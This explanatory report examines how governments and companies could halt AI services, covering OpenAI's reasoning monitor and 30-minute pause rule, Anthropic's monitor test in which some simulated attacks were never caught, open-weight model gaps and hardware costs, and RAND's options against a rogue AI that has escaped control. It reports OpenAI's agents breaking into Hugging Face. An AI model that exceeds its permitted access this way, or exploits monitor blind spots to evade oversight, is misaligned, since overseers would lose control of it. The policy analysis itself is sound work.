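AI companies have begun to build emergency stops, mainly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios reported in September 2026 that a monitoring system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

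The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, so a hesitant employee can't keep a suspicious agent running by postponing a decision. But it works only if the monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitor caught eight attacks in every trial, caught 12 in some trials but not others, and never caught the other 20. A single trial would on average have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. The 50% success rate that Axios quotes must count every attack the monitor caught at least once. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the real-world rate could be higher or lower.

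The business software company Salesforce sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the passwords and permissions the agent needs to act. This is far more precise than any network block. But none of the procedures Axios describes is a plan for withdrawing an entire model on a government's order, which would involve notifying cloud partners and customers and handling exemption requests from hospitals or banks.

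### Rival services and the open-weight gap

When one AI service closes, its users can move to another, as Ukrainians moved from VKontakte to Facebook. A government could prevent this by halting all the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. But people would still have open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

The best open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days it trailed the best closed models. He took its score on an index designed for comparing models over time, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the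 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights, and it will grow each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work. But people who want help with ordinary programming or writing may hardly notice even a ten-month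 gap.

### The hardware a strong copy needs

A strong AI model can be free to download, but running it takes expensive hardware. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of weights. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this many top-end chips cost more than 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

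A smaller installation is possible. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum cost at about 2 million yuan. That is close to an eighth of the cost of 64 accelerators, so it is probably the price of one server with eight accelerators. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face lists one Dell server model as compatible.

| Model | Hardware | Approximate cost | Who could run it |
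|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as recommended | 64 or more accelerators | 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | Cloud companies and large firms |
| Kimi K3, at minimum | Probably one server with eight accelerators | 2 million yuan ($280,000) | A small company or well-funded group |
| Small versions of DeepSeek-R1 | One Mac mini | The price of a home computer | Almost anyone |

The small DeepSeek models became popular in 2025 because people could run them at home without an internet connection. They were far weaker than the full DeepSeek-R1, which had 671 billion weights. Moonshot AI has not released small versions of Kimi K3. Just holding its weights in memory would take at least 25 Mac minis, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), and the connections between the machines would be too slow to run it well.

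Most people who use a large open-weight model therefore rent access from a hosting company. Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean all supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. A government could end much of the model's use by ordering these companies to stop offering it, as it would order the maker of a closed model. But each company would need a separate order, and Nebius is Dutch while the other four are American. Huawei also prepared its own accelerators to run the model that day, so an agreement that covered only American chips would not stop people from running it on Huawei's.

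### Copies downloaded before a halt

Mesh apps and downloaded models both work best for people who got them before the cut, as many Ugandans did with Bitchat. Someone who expects a halt on AI services can download a model while it's still available. A 1.4-terabyte model takes about three hours to download at one gigabit per second and about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second.

If a government ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, copies already downloaded would keep working, as installed VPN apps do after Apple removes them from its store. People could also pass the weights to others on a portable drive. The removal would mainly stop people who had not downloaded the model in time, who are also the least likely to have a serious purpose for it or the hardware to run it.

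In some ways a downloaded model is harder to suppress than a mesh app or a VPN. It is useful even with no other users nearby, and it doesn't need updates to evade censors, so it will work as well next year as it does today. Its owner could also offer it to others over the internet, and people in a country that blocked it could reach it with a VPN.

The owner still needs accelerators. A power draw of 45 kilowatts is too much for a home but would attract little attention in a factory or office building. Searching for such installations would be harder than inspecting the large data centres that serve millions of people. An amateur with a home computer would have to use a much weaker model.

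### What governments would need in order to halt AI

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. They distinguish between the capacities to restrict training (creating a model), post-training (adapting an existing one) and inference (running it).

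An order to halt an AI service depends on restricting inference, because a ban on new training would leave every existing model working. A restriction on post-training would stop people from adapting downloaded models for new purposes, but not from using them as they are.

Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The table shows some of the measures that are relevant to running models.

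| Measure | Use in a halt | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and continuously monitor data centres | Find large installations and confirm that they have stopped | High |
| Restrict work at the data centre | Stop a model on the machines there | High |
| Use chips that report their location | Find machines outside known data centres | Low |
| Build controls into the chips | Stop forbidden work wherever the chip is | Low |
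| Limit the release of model weights | Prevent new copies from spreading | High |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Reach small copies in private hands | Low |

The measures rated high work inside known data centres or before a model is released. Most measures for finding or stopping copies elsewhere are still undeveloped. The ratings cover only the technology, not political agreement. Governments have the technology to inspect each other's data centres, for example, but have not agreed to do so.

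Chips with built-in controls might eventually close part of this gap. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so an authority could disable them by withholding the licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence until they wore out, and countries that make their own chips could refuse to take part.

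### Data centres, copies and dependence

How easy it is to halt an AI service depends largely on where its weights are stored. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI system "relatively technically straightforward" if it is confined to data centres, but they doubt that anyone could do it once the system has spread to personal computers. They suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

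Closed models are easier to stop because their weights are stored in a limited number of large, guarded data centers. A cooperative provider could very probably stop one worldwide within hours. There is no comparable way to stop Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody has a list of its copies. Moonshot AI could close its own service, but services run by others would keep working.

The two cases are also close together in time. If open-weight models continue to trail by three to ten months, people will be able to download a model about as capable as today's best closed one before the end of 2027. Halting only closed models would delay access to a given level of capability by less than a year, unless governments also limited the release of new weights. Governments could still make good use of that time, for example by repairing the software flaws a new model could exploit.

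Even if a government can stop an AI service at its source, it may hesitate when hospitals, banks and its own offices use the model every day. A halt would create pressure for exemptions, as Iran's internet shutdowns did. Each exemption would keep the model running on some machines, and exempt users could share or sell their access.

Advance notice would reduce the harm, since customers could test a replacement before the service closed, but it would also give people time to download open-weight models. Good substitutes also make a halt easier for the public to bear, but if a rival model can do the same things, stopping one service does little to reduce the danger. A government can avoid this problem only when the reason for the halt is specific to one service, such as a data breach or a faulty safeguard.

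### Shutting down the internet to contain an AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examines three far more extreme responses to an AI that has escaped human control and spread around the world. The United States might be able to carry out each of them quickly and alone. It could explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it.

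The global internet has no central gateway like Iran's, so Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt the internet more widely.

| Method | Main obstacle | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes of the largest backbone networks | Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States | Connections through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the servers at the top of the Domain Name System | Twelve organisations run them, with nearly 2,000 copies worldwide | Connections by numerical address, and many name lookups for about a day |
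| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables | Satellites, private cables and links within countries |

Disrupting the Domain Name System may be the most practical of these methods, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. He also doubts that any of these methods would stop a highly capable AI from finding other ways to communicate.

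Shutting down the internet to stop an AI would severely harm people, because banking, emergency services, traffic control and the equipment that runs power stations and factories all use it to some extent. A national shutdown can achieve its purpose by stopping people from communicating, but disconnecting a dangerous AI would only contain it. Copies on disconnected machines would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet to coordinate the work.

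The other responses have equally serious problems. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and other nuclear powers could mistake explosions over their own territory for an attack. Vermeer thinks the specialised AI programs are more likely to work but still highly speculative, and people could lose control of them too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but says they would probably be better if the authorities know where the AI is running.

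RAND also ran four exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants said an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as the scenario assumed. Vermeer co-wrote that report, so it is not fully independent support for his view. Participants also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They wanted faster ways to identify the source of an attack and a detailed response plan prepared in advance.
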